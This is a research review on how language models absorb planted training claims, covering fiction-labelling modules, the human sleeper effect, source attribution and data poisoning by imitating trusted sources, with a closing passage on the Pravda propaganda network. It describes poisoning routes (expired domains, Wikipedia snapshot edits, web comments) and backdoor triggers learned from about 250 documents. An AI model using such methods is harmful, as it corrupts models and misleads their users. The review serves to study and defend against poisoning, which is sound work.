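To train the module, Penman needed examples of how a model should answer if it had learned a story as fiction. They came from a "teacher", a copy of the same model whose prompt contained the story and identified it as fictional. A "student" copy then trained on the documents through Goggles, with no such label. The module's own loss was

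KL on questions about the claims + KL on unrelated questions

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term trains the module to make the student treat the story as fiction, and the second penalizes changes to the student's other answers. Unlike the tag experiment, this method uses meta-learning deliberately. To improve the module, the training program worked backwards through short stretches of the student's training and calculated how different corrections would have changed the student's answers.

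Penman trained the module once, on about 4,000 generated subjects and four larger sets of documents, and then applied it unchanged to the four tests. The model still learned the stories but usually described them as fictional. Its scores on two general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error of the original model's.

A second version taught the model that the documents came from a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The model resisted the claims in 90% to 99% of answers, depending on the test. It named the supposed source mostly when asked whether something was real, and never in answer to neutral questions.

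In the long runs, resistance rose early and stayed high through all 656 steps, even though every batch of planted documents asserted the claim. But Goggles was active on those documents throughout. Penman did not test further training on the same claims with Goggles removed, so it is unknown whether the model would keep treating them as fiction.

In ablations, the module's own training became unstable when it received only an average over a document's tokens, when it had no information about the adapter's current output, or when its networks were purely linear. A version trained only on short runs scored 0.85 on the mixed entities but only 0.32 on Sheeran, and it badly damaged the model's general abilities. Restricting each correction to a single learned direction reduced the score on the novelists to 0.26.

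All the experiments used one 8-billion-weight model and one adapter design. Each new model or label needs its own module, and training one took about 190 hours of computing on H100 chips. The module cannot detect false text, so someone must decide in advance which documents pass through it. Penman reports that the label may not take effect if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the module, though the long runs succeeded at a tenth of that rate.

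In-context distillation, a simpler method, did at least as well where Penman tried it. It trains the model on the documents while also training it to match the answers of a copy whose prompt labels the documents as fiction. It scored 0.95 on Sheeran and 1.00 on the dentist, but it needs new questions and new answers from the copy for every subject.

### Why a random tag might work better than a plain warning

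It seems odd that a meaningless tag can affect what a model learns when a clear English warning cannot. The tag's effect was only partial, though, since the models also partly internalized definitions with the unreliable tag. A difference between the two experiments may explain the contrast.

In the tag experiment, a definition's tag indicated whether believing the definition would help the model predict the training questions, but the warnings on the planted documents gave no such information. If 10,000 documents claim that Sheeran won a gold medal and nothing else in the fine-tuning data depends on who won, believing the claim hardly worsens the model's predictions. It even helps the model predict the next document, which repeats the claim.

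The hypothesis is that understanding a warning is not enough to change what a model internalizes, and that the model must also have learned that claims with such warnings don't match other training data. In-context distillation fits this hypothesis because it adds training answers that the model can predict only by treating the claims as fiction.

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models to correct falsehoods. The training data contained 1,611 claims labelled false, each paired with a correction that the models had to learn to give, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary questions and answers. The models' average rejection rate for 200 new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. However, all the test claims were false, so a model that had learned to reject more claims, whether true or false, would also have improved.

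The hypothesis has a weakness. In pretraining, models have already read many fact-checks and satire notices, as well as other pages that often contradict the claims those notices dismiss. If that is enough to teach distrust, the models should have started fine-tuning already inclined to discount the planted documents. Perhaps the warnings in these experiments were too unlike real ones, which would fit the forum result. Or the cause may be repetition. Each tagged definition was a single line that the model saw ten or twenty times, while each planted claim appeared in thousands of different documents. That much repetition might overcome even a learned distrust of tags.

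Researchers could test these explanations by training a model on data in which warnings reliably mark false documents. The model would first train on documents about several hundred invented people, half of them with warnings, and on separate questions and answers that contradict the warned documents and agree with the rest. A control model would train on the same material with the warnings assigned at random. Both models would then train on documents about new people, again with warnings on half, but without questions and answers to show which documents are accurate.

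If the hypothesis is right, the first model should believe the new warned documents less than the control model does, but believe the unwarned ones about equally. If it believed both less, that would suggest it had become more sceptical of everything. Varying the number of documents per person from one to several thousand would show whether repetition overwhelms the effect. Replacing the warning with a random string would show how much the warning's meaning adds to the effect of its track record.

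## Forgetting the source: language models and the human sleeper effect

In the experiments with warnings, models mostly believed the planted claims as soon as training ended. People usually discount a claim from a doubtful source at first, but it may become more persuasive over time as they remember the claim and their doubt fades. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Recent work on AI agents borrows the idea, although the human evidence is mixed and a model can lose track of a source in quite different ways than a person does.

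### From army films to Pravda

During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers propaganda films called *Why We Fight*. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared the opinions of soldiers who had seen a film with those of soldiers who had not. The difference was greater nine weeks after the film than five days after it (Kumkale and Albarracín, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, 2004). In their 1949 book, Hovland and his colleagues suggested that some soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, then forgot its source but remembered its message.

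That study had only one source, so it could not show whether distrust made the difference. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four topics and varied the name at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which only 1% considered trustworthy. The researchers asked for the students' opinions five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions.

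The middle columns below show the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage in which it moved away. The last column, from Kumkale and Albarracín's later analysis, shows how opinion changed over the next four weeks among students who had read the article attributed to a distrusted source. This change is in standard deviations, a measure of how much opinions varied between people.

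| Topic | Trusted source, at once | Distrusted source, at once | Distrusted source, later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6 | 13.3 | +0.14 |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0 | 0.0 | +0.28 |
| Steel shortage | 22.9 | −3.8 | +0.32 |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9 | 16.7 | +0.13 |

All four later changes are positive, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Meanwhile, the articles from trusted sources lost some of their effect, so the gap between the sources narrowed.

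The students had learned about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% of factual quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. But their acceptance of the claims differed between the two kinds of source, much as in the tag experiment.

Most students could still name the source after four weeks, which ruled out simple forgetting. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people remember both the claim and the source but stop connecting them. Someone might remember reading a Pravda article but not think of it when asked about submarines.

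Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some people of the source just before the delayed questions. The reminder brought back the difference between trusted and distrusted sources. This is strong evidence for dissociation, because people could not have applied their old doubts if they had completely forgotten the source.

### Why a narrowing gap is not enough

By the early 1970s most social psychology textbooks included the sleeper effect, but two papers questioned it. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, found that it appeared only under restrictive conditions, in subgroups divided by personality. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, had meant to use the effect to study something else, but could not produce it in seven attempts with 656 people.

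Their participants watched a videotaped argument, such as one against routine medical check-ups, and gave their opinions soon afterwards and again about two weeks later. Agreement with the distrusted sources barely changed. The experiments were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale.

Gillig and Greenwald also found that no earlier laboratory study had reported a statistically reliable rise in persuasion. Researchers had reported that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources shrank, which can happen just because people forget what a trusted source told them. The 1949 study did report a rise, but only for some of its questions, and it gave no rule for choosing those questions in advance. Dissociation doesn't have to produce a rise. If people forget the message as fast as they forget to doubt it, their opinions may never change.

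Psychologists now distinguish two kinds of sleeper effect. In the absolute kind, people who had a reason to doubt a message come to agree with it more over time, and their agreement rises more than that of people who never received it. In the relative kind, the distrusted message merely loses less of its influence over time than a trusted one. If a message from a hated source first pushes people away from its position, their later drift back to where they started can resemble a sleeper effect, but it is only the backlash fading.

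### Doubt that comes after the message

Charles Gruder and colleagues argued in 1978 that most studies that failed to find an absolute sleeper effect had not met the conditions for one. The message has to be persuasive by itself, the discounting cue (the reason for doubt) has to cancel the message's effect at first, and people have to stop connecting the cue with the message while the message can still persuade them. When their experiments met these conditions, agreement with the message did rise over time.

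*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) then reported 16 computerized experiments and a repeat of Gruder's. The experiments included 29 tests. People learned about the doubtful source before the message in 14 of them and after it in 15. The average effect, weighting each test equally, was −0.02 when they learned about the source before the message and +0.11 when they learned about it after. Four of the 15 "after" tests gave a significant sleeper effect, compared with one of the 14 "before" tests, and that one failed to replicate. In the repeat of Gruder's experiment, which had a six-week delay, the effect of the full-length message was +0.30 when people learned about the source afterward and −0.08 when they learned about it first.

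Pratkanis and colleagues explained this by differential decay. In their account, the message and the cue act like two opposing messages, and the one that arrives first has the longer-lasting effect. Suppose the message moves opinion up 10 points and the cue moves it down 10. If the effect of the message halves every four weeks and that of the cue halves every week, the net effect after t weeks is

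10 × (1/2)^(t/4) − 10 × (1/2)^t

The opinion measure starts at 0, rises to 3.4 after one week and 4.4 after four weeks, then falls to 1.2 after twelve weeks. A study that measures opinion too late can therefore miss the effect.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets in a meta-analysis. The table gives the average change in agreement from the first test to the delayed test, again in standard deviations.

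| What people received | Data sets | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a trusted source | 47 | −0.21 |
| Message with no cue | 17 | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 72 | +0.08 |
| No message | 13 | +0.08 |

On average, people with a reason to doubt the message changed their attitudes no more than people who never saw it, so there was only a relative sleeper effect. But when the reason for doubt came after the message, and people were able and motivated to think about the message, for example because they had read it more than once or because it affected them directly, their agreement rose by about 0.25 on average, significantly more than without a message.

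Explicit disclaimers produced a larger rise (0.22) than doubtful sources did (0.02), partly because the disclaimers came after the message. This difference matters for the comparison with language models because a warning in a training document is more like a disclaimer than like a name such as Pravda. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a more recent study of warnings on fake news, likewise found that the warnings helped only briefly.

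Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Opinion rose most where it had moved least at first, as the theory predicts, but Kumkale and Albarracín concede that this may be partly a statistical necessity. A group that happens to score low on the first test will tend to score higher on the next. Only 11 data sets reported how many people remembered the cue, although forgetting or dissociation is central to every explanation. In those 11, the rise was larger where fewer people remembered the cue.

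### How people judge where a memory came from

Source amnesia means remembering a claim but forgetting where it came from. In 1993 Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay explained such errors in an influential account of what they called source monitoring. They argued that people usually infer a memory's origin from its qualities, such as how vivid it is or what else they remember about the occasion, rather than from a label stored with it. Someone can therefore come to remember a story they heard as something they saw.

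Familiarity can mislead people. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes a possible reason why repeated statements seem truer. People may recognize the content but forget that they encountered it earlier in the same experiment, so they attribute it to another, more believable source.

Whether a memory can be separated from its source may depend on when people learn about the source. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that if people know the source in advance, it shapes their whole understanding of a story, but if they learn about it afterwards, they store it separately and the link can fade. The study used a 45-minute delay to give the link time to fade.

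Source monitoring is a more useful comparison for language models than simple forgetting because it separates three ways a model can fail: it may not store information about a claim's origin, may not retrieve that information when the claim comes up, or may not use it to judge the claim.

### Training a model to cite its documents

Ordinary training does little to teach a model which document a fact came from, since the model rarely has to predict that. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) set out to teach a model this. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people and had an identifier made from parts of their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one original document.

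The researchers then trained the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, using only half of the documents. They tested whether it could cite documents from the other half, which it had read but never practised citing. The software allowed only identifiers that existed in the training data.

The position of the identifier made a great difference. Results were poor when it appeared only once, at either the beginning or the end of the document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model linked a single identifier to the whole document, whereas a question concerns just one fact. Another disadvantage of putting the identifier at the beginning is that the model never has to predict it from the text that follows. The same is true of a reliability tag placed before the alias.

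Two methods worked. The first repeated the identifier after every sentence. When the model then answered a question correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. The second put the identifier once at the end of the document and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Reciting recreates the context in which the model learned the identifier.

Neither method worked well unless the model also saw copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. When the researchers instead copied facts into other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not. This is a kind of source amnesia that more repetition does not fix.

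Surname fragments in the identifiers might have helped the model guess, but it still scored 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. It also gave largely different citations for two questions about people with the same surname. A greater limitation is that repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

All the documents in this experiment were equally reliable, so the results do not show whether a model that can cite a source also discounts a bad one. When the sources are described in the prompt, a model can recognize which is more reliable and still give that little weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that three Qwen models with 27 billion weights could pick out the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, yet swapping the sources' records changed the models' choices by no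 more than 4 percentage points. Other models that were similarly good at recognizing the better source responded much more to the swap.

### A sense of when, but not of where

Models retain some information about their own training without being trained to. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned six sets of aliases one after another and averaged its activations for each set. When they projected the averages onto a plane, the six points lay roughly on a line in the order of training.

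The lines from four separate runs with different data were nearly parallel, and the researchers think the model probably had this direction before fine-tuning. A direction that separated aliases the model had seen from aliases it had not also put the six sets in the right order, so the signal may be closer to familiarity than to a date. The researchers tested simpler explanations, including the size of the activations and the model's confidence, but these left most of the signal unexplained.

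In one of their follow-up experiments, especially relevant to source amnesia, every alias appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. If the model remembered individual documents, probes should be able to identify the stage in which it had seen a particular question. They did so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and the signal vanished after further training on all the data in mixed order. The signal for whole sets of aliases had survived the same further training.

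So the model retained rough information about how recently it had encountered a subject, but almost nothing about the particular text. In the terms of Johnson and her co-authors, this is a quality from which the model might infer an origin. But recency is a poor guide to reliability, since a good source and a bad one can be equally recent.

AI agents with a lasting memory can lose a source in a more literal sense, because they save notes and reread them in later sessions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) applies source monitoring and the sleeper effect to these agents, arguing that content can persist in their memory without reliable information about its origin. Since the notes are stored text, a developer can prevent this loss by saving the source with each one, but no remedy this simple exists for a claim that training has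 spread across billions of weights.

### Where people and models differ

People in the sleeper studies knew the source when they first judged the message, and the connection between the two weakened later. In the tag experiment, the model apparently never learned the link from alias to tag, since probes could not detect it in the standard word order. "Amnesia" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it implies that the link was learned and then lost.

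The position of a cue that a source is unreliable affects people and models differently. People's doubt tends to persist if the cue comes before the message and to fade if it comes after. For models, a tag at the end often has little effect even at first, and a disclaimer at the start can also fail.

Within a single prompt, models can apply a late cue, though incompletely. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested conversations in which a value stated early either remained valid or was replaced near the end. The researchers hid the original statement from the model to measure how much its answer depended on it. Averaged over eight models, this dependence was less than half as strong when the value had been replaced, but it did not disappear. No time passes in such a test, so the remaining influence reflects incomplete discounting rather than a sleeper effect.

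It is unclear whether reminding a model of a claim's source would restore its doubt, as it did for people in Kelman and Hovland's 1953 study. The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted in models mostly survived a general warning about false training data, but Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the particular source. A comparable test would name the claim's source when questioning the model.

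The largest difference is that a person's memory changes over nine weeks whatever the person does, while a model's weights change only with training. For a model, the equivalent of a delay is further training on other text. A sleeper effect would mean that a claim the model had discounted became more influential during that training, without new evidence for it. A model that accepted a claim despite a warning does not show the effect, because it never discounted the claim. None of the experiments described so far has tested for this.

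### A test for a sleeper effect in a model

Such a test could use claims about several thousand invented people, which researchers would assign at random to five groups:

- claims from a source with a good record
- claims from a source with a bad record, named before the claim
- claims that later training documents retract
- claims with no source
- claims that the model never sees

In the third group, the model first learns the claim from one document and then learns from another that it was false, which is the closest equivalent to doubt that comes after the message. For the second group, the researchers would first have to teach the model the sources' records, as in stage one of the tag experiment.

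Before continuing, researchers would check Gruder's conditions. Claims presented without a source should be clearly more believable to the model than claims it was never shown, and the source's bad record or the retraction should remove most of that difference. If neither did, there would be no discounting to wear off. If belief fell below the level for unseen claims, a later rise might be a backlash fading rather than a sleeper effect.

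The researchers would then continue training on ordinary text that mentions neither the people nor the sources, and test copies of the model after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With D as the average log-odds of the claimed answer for discounted claims, and B as the same average for claims the model never saw, the effect after t steps is

sleeper effect = (Dₜ − D₀) − (Bₜ − B₀)

Suppose D rises from −2.0 to −1.2 while B rises from −2.1 to −1.9. The effect is then 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Subtracting the change in B corrects for the possibility that further training makes the model more likely to give any answer of that type. The researchers should also require D to rise, since the formula would give a positive result if both fell but B fell faster. Comparing discounted claims only with trusted ones would repeat the mistake of the early human studies, because the gap between them could narrow just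 from trusted claims fading.

Finally, the researchers would name the source in the question. They would also need to give this reminder to a model that had learned the sources' records but had seen the claims without any source. If the reminder lowered belief equally in both models, the prompt would be giving them a new reason for doubt. If it lowered belief more in the model that had learned who made the claim, that model's weights must have kept some link between the claim and its source.

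The result would also help to decide between explanations of implicit meta-learning. Under the selective retrieval hypothesis, a model stores every claim but learns not to retrieve those from bad sources. If so, further training might undo that learning before it erases the claims, and belief in them would then rise. There is a hint of this in the experiments on updating facts, where an old fact sometimes came back after later updates. But if the model never stored the claims in a form it could use for answers, belief in them should stay near the level for claims it never saw, even after unrelated training.

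## Planting false claims by imitating trusted sources

A model can favor reliable sources only if something in the text distinguishes them, such as a newspaper's name, a web address or formal prose. Someone who wants a model to absorb a falsehood can copy most of these signs. In the tag experiment, the tag "qwerty" made models absorb the statement that followed it more readily, and the researchers could just as easily put it before a false statement.

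Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change a model's behaviour or beliefs. It becomes authority mimicry when the planted text has the style, format or attribution of a trusted source. Researchers have shown that planted text can change models, and that it could plausibly get into web-based training data. There is much less evidence that planted text works better when it looks trustworthy.

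### Four ways to borrow a reputation

Copying a trusted source's style is the easiest way to imitate it, because a language model can rewrite almost any claim as an encyclopedia entry. The experiments in which models favored newspaper-style biographies are some evidence that this could work.

False attribution means crediting a claim to a respected organization that never made it. For example, an article on an unknown website might cite a health agency for a finding the agency never published. The article still has the unknown website's address, so false attribution can work only if the model gives weight to names within the text.

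An attacker who alters a trusted source itself can make a false claim appear at that source's real web address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed two feasible ways to do this. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so someone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. Other datasets rely on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which can preserve a false edit even if editors soon remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

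The slowest method is to publish accurate material for a long time and then insert a falsehood. The closest evidence comes from the tag experiment, where a tag that usually marked correct definitions also lent credibility to the rare wrong ones. Under the Bayesian formula for a source's record, a source that was right in all 98 known cases has a 99% chance of being right next time, and one exposed falsehood lowers this only to 98%.

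### Planted claims and planted triggers

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted misinformation in The Pile, a public training dataset. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, so the model trained on the false articles alongside reputable ones. The researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation in 2,000 articles that cost about US$5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

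TechSpot reported that the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. The study shows that a small amount of false text can affect a model even when it is mixed with reputable articles. It doesn't show that a medical style helped, because the researchers compared the models with ones trained on clean data, not with ones trained on the same claims in casual prose.

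Alber and colleagues estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would require 40,000 such articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the effect of false text depends on its proportion of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the effect of another kind of attack depends instead on the absolute number of poison samples.

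Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a particular trigger string and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, trained on about 260 billion tokens, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

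This result concerns a behaviour rather than a belief. The trigger string is absent from ordinary text, so even a larger corpus contains nothing that contradicts what the planted documents teach the model about it. A false claim about vaccines competes with all the other text about vaccines, and a larger corpus usually contains more of that text. A claim about an obscure person may have no such competition, so a small fixed number of documents might be enough to plant it, but the study did not test this.

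It is also uncertain how well familiarity protects a fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized ones when models trained on false versions, but the training data included no other text that could reinforce related truths.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a planted behaviour can survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, a question Souly and colleagues had left open.

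### False text on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need to own or alter a website's main text, because many sites let strangers comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

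3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first is the share of about 182,000 crawled pages that had a recognizable comment system. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted the text, and the third is the share of those pages that passed the language and quality filters.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Dolma 3 is a finished dataset. The estimate also assumes that sites would accept the comments, although some have protections that aren't visible in a saved page.

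Comments on a website appear under the site's own address. If a model or developer gives more credit to everything from a respected site, a stranger's comment there gets the same credit as an edited article.

Imitation might also help earlier, during data filtering. Graf and colleagues note that developers often train quality filters to favor text that resembles Wikipedia or seems educational. A false article in that style could be more likely to enter the dataset, even if the model then learned no more from it than from any other page.

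The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included short passages favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to new statements favoring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table gives the results as percentages before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on clean examples of helpful replies.

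| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million weights, before | After | 1.3 billion weights, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

In the larger model, even the smallest dose shifted preferences by 11 points, but little of the shift remained after instruction tuning. The largest model is tiny by current standards, and a preference between companies may be easier to change than a well-established fact.

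The researchers also tried a transcript of a user and an assistant, a question and answer, and plain text without labels. At the highest dose, all three formats shifted the models by 17 to 21 points before instruction tuning. None of them imitated a trusted source, so planted text can evidently have an effect without doing so.

### From a false answer to a false decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. When tested directly, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

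The models then played a guessing game. The board showed eight cities, and a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

The rule corrects any single wrong answer, so a false belief is less likely to decide the game. But the rule explains only part of the gap. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model chose the false side only 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth. False training also caused other errors. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, picked the right city 88.1% of the time after true training and 61.7% after false training,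 and most of the additional mistakes were cities that no training statement had named as the capital.

A second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on 100 passages containing the false claim, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model then said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The false claim came from social media, so here too it had an effect without appearing authoritative.

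### How models rank sources in a prompt

Experiments with prompts provide indirect evidence about which sources training has taught models to favor. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 openly available models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, with a different source for each. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of the answer in table A:

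source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Subtracting the second probability removes any bias toward one of the facts itself. The researchers also swapped the order of the tables, because models often favor whichever comes first or last.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the sources were invented, so the models could not have known their records. A name that sounded like a local newspaper was enough to make most models prefer a source to an individual, which is direct evidence that authority mimicry can work in a prompt. The models also tended to side with newspapers that had larger circulations and social media users who had more followers. An attacker can invent those numbers as well as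 the name.

The researchers believe that models learn these preferences from human judgments in their training data, but they did not test this.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) shows that models can rank sources by reliability and still repeat claims from unreliable ones. In its hardest task, the only relevant document in the prompt was unreliable, such as fan fiction or an unsigned conspiracy text, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. Every model answered from it more than 35% of the time, and most nearly always did, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy documents. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Models that reasoned at length before answering did best, so newer models may be harder to fool than those in the test.

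The models did worse with real news articles than with generated documents in very different styles. The researchers suggest this was because the reliable and unreliable articles were written in similar styles. If so, unreliable sources benefit from sounding like professional journalism.

Earlier evidence suggests otherwise. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone did little to make a passage more persuasive and sometimes made it less so. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question helped considerably. The researchers left out the web addresses, so they tested the effect of an authoritative style, not a named source's reputation.

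The effect of style may depend on the type of question. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that false text in the style of Wikipedia or a scientific reference was more misleading on simple factual questions, while news reports and confident language were more misleading on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

### Authority against repetition

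Repeating a claim in a prompt can outweigh the authority of its source. When *Whose Facts Win?* showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models favored the repeated claim. Repetition shifted the models' preference by 30 points on average, and by 34 points when the two copies were attributed to different users. But when a single table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported the claim.

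Repetition works less well against a fact when the model also knows related facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected questions that models had answered correctly every time, then showed the models other agents giving a wrong answer. As more agents gave the wrong answer, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on facts where it knew little about related subjects, but only from 90% to 80% where it also answered related questions consistently.

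The evidence from training also suggests that repeating a claim influences models more than imitating a trusted source, though no experiment has compared the two directly at scale. Slocum and colleagues found that famous names made no difference when thousands of documents supported the same false claim. Someone who can publish a claim on thousands of pages, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does, may therefore gain little from imitating a respected source. Imitation could matter more for someone who can plant only a few documents, or when true and false versions of a claim are about equally common.

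No published study appears to have shown that models absorb more from planted text in real pretraining when the text imitates a trusted source. The experiments that found an effect of tags, outlet names or style used fine-tuning, and the pretraining studies of planted text did not compare trusted sources with untrusted ones. Still, it is reasonable to infer from these separate findings that models are vulnerable to such imitation.

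### Defences and what they miss

A provenance check establishes where a text came from and whether it has changed. A developer could compare a downloaded page with a record of its original contents, which would reveal whether a new owner had replaced it. Checking the page's true address would also expose one that only claims to come from a health agency. But provenance doesn't establish truth, so a false claim would still pass if it came from a source that had spent years building a good record, or from a comment on a genuine news site.

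Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added material. These suggestions still need testing, but they did test what happens when a language model rewrites pages before training, as some developers now do. Rewriting could remove a copied style, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

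Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, should make some attacks harder, because exact copies can be effective. Slocum and colleagues found that, with the number of training steps fixed, repeating far fewer distinct documents worked about as well for plausible false claims. For one implausible claim, reducing 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. But in the study by Graf and colleagues, a filter for duplicate documents did not reduce the number of planted comments that got through. The same comment on two different pages produces two different documents, and an attacker can also reword it.

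Removing all repetition would also discard useful evidence, because independent sources that agree make a claim more credible. *Whose Facts Win?* instead trains a small model to give the same answer whether or not a claim appears twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources. But the method works on documents in a prompt and doesn't change what a model learns from repeated documents in training.

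Corroboration means checking a claim against other evidence. Alber and colleagues checked models' medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This method needs a trusted database, so it is of little use for breaking news or obscure people. Checking claims against the web instead could make matters worse if many pages repeat the same coherent falsehood.

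Ordinary tests may not reveal when these defences fail. The poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and a model that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test than one trained on true capitals. Correcting a planted claim may not undo all of its effects. When Tian and Rizoiu later trained such models on the true capitals, direct answers became correct again, but decisions that depended on those facts did not fully recover.

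## Propaganda networks and chatbot training data

The Pravda network is a group of automated pro-Kremlin websites that copy other outlets and publish huge numbers of articles for very few readers. It shares its name, the Russian word for "truth", with the Soviet newspaper. Some researchers believe that the network's real audience is language models. They use the term LLM grooming for the tactic of flooding the open web with claims so that language models absorb or retrieve them. The network is the best-documented case outside the laboratory, but most of the evidence is about what chatbots find when they search the web, not what models learn in training.

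### Millions of articles, few readers

VIGINUM, a French government service that counters foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024, when it knew of five websites. A year later, the American Sunlight Project found 97, as reported in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Some sites target a country, while others target a language, NATO or a head of state.

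The sites publish nothing original. Software copies articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, then translates and posts them, often on several sites at once. The researchers found identical pages on the sites for North Korea and Syria.

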